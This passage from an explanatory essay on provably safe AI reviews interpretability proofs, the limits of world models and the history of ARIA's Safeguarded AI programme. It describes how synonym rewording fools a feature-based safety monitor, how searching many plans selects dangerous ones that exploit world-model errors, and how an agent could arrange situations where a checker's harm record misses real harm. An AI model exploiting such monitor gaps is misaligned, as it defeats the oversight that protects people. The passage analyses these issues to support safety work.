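Later work studied larger networks, but the guarantees have not scaled with them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied the approach to a type of layer that the earlier networks lacked, in networks that do clock arithmetic. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applied it to a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the networks that pick the largest number. It obtained useful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model, and describes the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

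Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied five families of language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Researchers often interpret such models through a second, simpler network that imitates part of the model and has features people can label. In one example, the simpler network's most active features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen concerned pathogens. Replacing a word with a synonym changed these to features about workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on them would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

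Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the real model when words were replaced with synonyms. Retraining the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reduced that limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proven to survive the replacements. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases after one word was replaced with a synonym. The verifier could handle only one layer at a time. Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the stand-in is accurate, and someone would still have to show that the model is safe.

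The Alignment Research Center supported the work by Gross and colleagues, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and treats the work as a step towards less strict kinds of mathematical explanation. The proofs may still be useful as a test of interpretability. The AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents them as one, on the grounds that if researchers really understand a network, their understanding should help them prove something about it.

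### What cheap proofs change

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, the best AI system they could cite had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, most of which were already familiar to mathematicians. They predicted that AI would soon transform theorem proving, and they were right. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong analysis, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025. The difficulty of finding proofs is no longer a strong objection to these proposals.

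The proposals are most useful where the specification is clear and the world model is reliable, as with a cryptographic protocol or the DNA machine's control program. Engineers can also now feasibly repeat the safety proof after every change, a requirement that used to be a serious obstacle.

Proofs that are easy to produce can help with assumptions by showing which ones matter. For the heater, a theorem prover could derive the first section's formula for the hottest possible temperature, which combines the thermometer's error, the delay and the largest disturbance. An engineer then knows what to measure and how much error is tolerable. But someone still has to measure how much the sun warms the tank in summer, because the prover cannot derive that.

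Measurements in biology may take years of laboratory work. AI can help plan experiments, search the scientific literature and suggest missing parts of a model, and supporters expect a lot from this. It will probably speed up modelling considerably, but researchers will still have to wait for cells and patients to respond. An AI system that writes the world model can also introduce errors, so supporters want people to be able to audit the result.

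A strong theorem prover also makes contradictory assumptions in a model more dangerous. In standard logic, such assumptions imply every statement. Suppose a heater's model assumes both that the heater is always either on or off and that it is neither while it switches. A prover could then prove that the tank never passes 100 degrees, or that it never passes 20. A human mathematician would probably notice the problem, but an automated search for any valid proof might find the contradiction first because it gives the shortest proof. Engineers can guard against this by finding a concrete situation in which all the assumptions are true.

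### Searching for errors in the world model

Similar problems arise when an AI system searches for the best action. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous but passes a safety checker. If the system picked one plan at random, the danger would be small. But a capable system might compare 10 million plans and choose the one with the highest score. About ten of those plans would be dangerous and pass the checker, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

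Whether the system picks a dangerous plan depends on how the plans' scores relate to the world model's errors. If they are unrelated, the chosen plan is still dangerous only one time in a million. But there is reason to expect a link, because precautions usually require time or money. A plan that skips a precaution will score well if the world model doesn't show why the precaution is needed. The system would then tend to choose plans that score well because of the model's errors, even if it had no hostile intent and could not detect that the model was wrong.

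The adversarial examples covered earlier are an extreme case, because an attacker who searches for errors finds ones that ordinary photographs seldom reveal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses a related problem, Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.

A world model has to be right about every plan the system might find, not just most plans or the ones people have tried. A model that never underestimates danger would meet this standard, since the only errors a search could find would be false alarms. A probabilistic guarantee may not, unless the probability applies to the plans the system selects.

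The bound from Bengio and colleagues works well here because it covers all actions at once when the true theory has the most weight. But they describe another way an agent could get around a checker. The checker may learn about harm from a record, such as a sensor reading or a report, that is accurate except in a few unusual situations. An agent could try to bring about one of those situations so that the record shows no harm even though harm has occurred.

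Developers can also leave the system little room for manipulation by limiting its choice of answers. Some supporters suggest accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, its choice could convey about 10 bits. The restriction works for a question such as which of four numbers is the largest, but not for a request for a useful new drug, which has many acceptable answers that people would want the system to search among.

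## The UK Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is spending £59 million on the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the original plan was to build the kind of checker that paper describes. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027, so its results are still incomplete.

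### The 2024 thesis

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) begins by arguing that testing can expose dangerous answers from an AI system, but finding none gives little confidence about prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a proven limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome that would hold for every plausible starting condition.

A "gatekeeper" would enforce this limit. AI models and human experts would write a world model and a safety specification, and people would review every change. Other AI models would train a controller for the task and search for a proof that it met the specification. A small, verified program would check the proof, and only a controller whose proof passed could be deployed. The gatekeeper could also check each action while the system ran. Dalrymple cites the black-box version of the Simplex architecture covered earlier for this runtime check.

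One sample specification allows the AI at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose the model of a power grid has 100,000 equally likely scenarios, each with one person at risk, and 50 of these people are harmed without the AI. A controller that prevents all 50 harms but causes 15 new ones fails, because only 10 new ones are allowed. A controller that prevents 10 and causes 5 passes, although it leaves 45 people harmed instead of 15. The rule gives priority to doing no harm, as the designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system did. It also depends on the world model being right about what would have happened without the AI.

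### Grids, trials and phone networks

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas. One would build the tools, including a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. The machine-learning area would train a controller with proven safety limits and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without them. In the applications area, an organisation would run such a system in production.

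The suggested domains included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating capacity in mobile phone networks. On its website in April 2025, ARIA promised safety guarantees like those people expect "for nuclear power and passenger aviation".

The selection criteria favoured systems that suit proofs. Scientists should already understand the domain and be able to measure it, and small differences in starting conditions should not make predictions unreliable. These criteria would rule out many of the biological examples that critics use. Dalrymple's list of areas under exploration nevertheless included predicting the weather, a standard example of a chaotic system.

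Dalrymple also hoped the demonstrations would help create a worldwide scientific consensus that people could use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees, until the world was safe enough to relax the restriction. In a simplified game-theoretic model, AI developers and governments would have reason to agree if the restriction lasted less than about 15 years and AI used under it delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI during that time.

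ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first phase of applications work and planned to spend another £8.4 million on a second. The first phase was for preparation, such as finding out what customers needed and collecting data. ARIA estimated in its 2024 tender notice that two to four groups would then receive significant funding to apply the tools. Nine teams had joined the applications area by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

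### The cancelled £18 million grant

ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning area to one non-profit organisation through a single £18 million grant. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, but ARIA stopped the selection shortly before then. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published that November, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that they would more likely than not choose nobody. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded Dalrymple's expectations. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to Dalrymple, because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default".

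ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools and widened their scope to include verifying software and hardware. It said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

No proof had failed, and nobody at ARIA gave a failed proof as a reason for the cancellation. The many AI results in mathematics in 2026 suggest that Dalrymple was right about proof search. But the machine-learning area was also supposed to train controllers that are easy to verify and to help experts write formal world models. Success in pure mathematics is weaker evidence that AI will manage those tasks without a dedicated effort. The cancellation also removed the part of the programme that was to test whether a controller with a proof could outperform one without.

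### Dropping the second phase for physical systems

In early 2026 ARIA also abandoned the second phase of applications in physical systems. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the second phase was meant to demonstrate a way to deploy AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot, but faster progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

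A gatekeeper reduces the risk only from AI systems that have to go through it. If anyone can use an equally capable model without one, a successful demonstration on a power grid leaves most of the danger in place. The assumption that failed here was a strategic one about who would have access to powerful AI, and no theorem depended on it.

In the November interview, Dalrymple had given two further reasons for moving towards software. AI might change society sooner than expected, so the programme had to have an effect sooner. Engineers also get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical industries. The new leading example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to be connected by dedicated wires and now use the internet. Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS programme of verified software for military vehicles, was about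 to become ARIA's chief executive.

### The second thesis

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published that May, Ammann says the £18 million was moved because of the pace of AI progress. She also judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The tools still serve the original vision, but the programme has retreated substantially from its 2024 political plan.

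Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, so that "the trust base", meaning what people still have to trust, "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This is close to Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a proof moves the difficulty into the world model. Ammann responds by funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification, and monitors that check whether a running system's observations still match its model.

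Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the language of a proof checker. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. However, a program that never made files smaller could also satisfy that property. The property also doesn't cover a malicious file that an attacker wrote by hand, because no compressor produced it.

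In the same letter, Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 programming tasks. Off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for between 27% and 82% of the tasks, depending on the proof language. Newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so it tested writing verified code, which is becoming easier, and not writing specifications, which Ammann describes as "genuinely hard".

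### Cybersecurity in eight-week cycles

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, makes the case for starting with cybersecurity. An attacker who only sends data to a computer has to make the computer's code behave in a way its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify all acceptable behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, this kind of attack cannot succeed.

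This argument depends on how much of the machine the model includes, as shown by the timing attacks that seL4's proofs left out. The call acknowledges that many processors lack a formal description of their behaviour. It also excludes phishing, misconfigured systems and compromised suppliers, and estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

The call offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and an independent "red team" to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to build and verify a component, the red team has one week to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

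This schedule depends on verification becoming far faster. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, which is more than Fisher and colleagues estimate. At ARIA's rate, a team of four would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. The call allows each team an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, to speed up the work with AI.

The programme needs a red team because proofs have limits. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, the assumed threats may leave out real attacks, and assumptions may "fail in deployment". Repeated attacks are a good way to look for these gaps. One week is short compared with the six that HACMS gave its attackers, but this red team can watch the work throughout and use AI.

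ARIA chose eight projects and gave them £22 million, about four times what it had offered for the first phase of physical applications. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The earliest start date in the call was 1 September 2026, so by December the teams could have finished at most one full cycle. On its programme page, ARIA describes the projects' aims but reports no red-team results.

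### Plans and results

| Area | Planned in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | In progress, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | A controller with proven safety limits that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled before ARIA awarded the main grant |
| Applications | A system in production, controlling or advising on a physical process | First phase funded, second phase dropped, eight cybersecurity projects started |

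The programme page highlights one of the original applications teams, which is led by people from the start-up HASH and studies the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified where the approach might be useful. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. The page reports no measured improvement in deliveries and no safety guarantee for a working supply chain.

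That is roughly what the first phase required, since deployment was planned for the second. The page describes no results for electricity grids or clinical trials, though the teams may have published findings elsewhere. Judging by ARIA's own account, the programme has not yet shown whether a gatekeeper can control a physical system in service.

The theory projects have gone further, as expected given their earlier start. ARIA funded 22 of them, and they are supposed to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed at least seven as closed, which may only mean that their funding had ended. The papers Ammann cites include one from April 2026 on ways to combine Lyapunov functions, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project. Lyapunov functions are quantities, like V in the adaptive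 control example, that show a system is stable. Methods for combining them could help engineers prove a large system safe one part at a time, but engineers would still need a model of each part.

### Outside views

Few outsiders appear to have assessed the programme. The University of Oxford said in its announcement that the work will help people deploy advanced AI responsibly, but it leads two of the funded projects. Traders in a play-money prediction market, *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published*, put the chance that even a toy version would appear by mid-2025 at 1%. That forecast is weak evidence about the programme's eventual success, because the market was tiny and Dalrymple had promised a demonstration only by the end of the programme.

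The new focus makes sense if the aim is to produce something useful by 2027, because verified software has a better record than most of the learned controllers described in earlier sections. For the same reason, a firewall that survives the red team would be only weak evidence for the 2024 claim about grids and clinical trials. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. A team chosen then would have at most a year before the programme ends.
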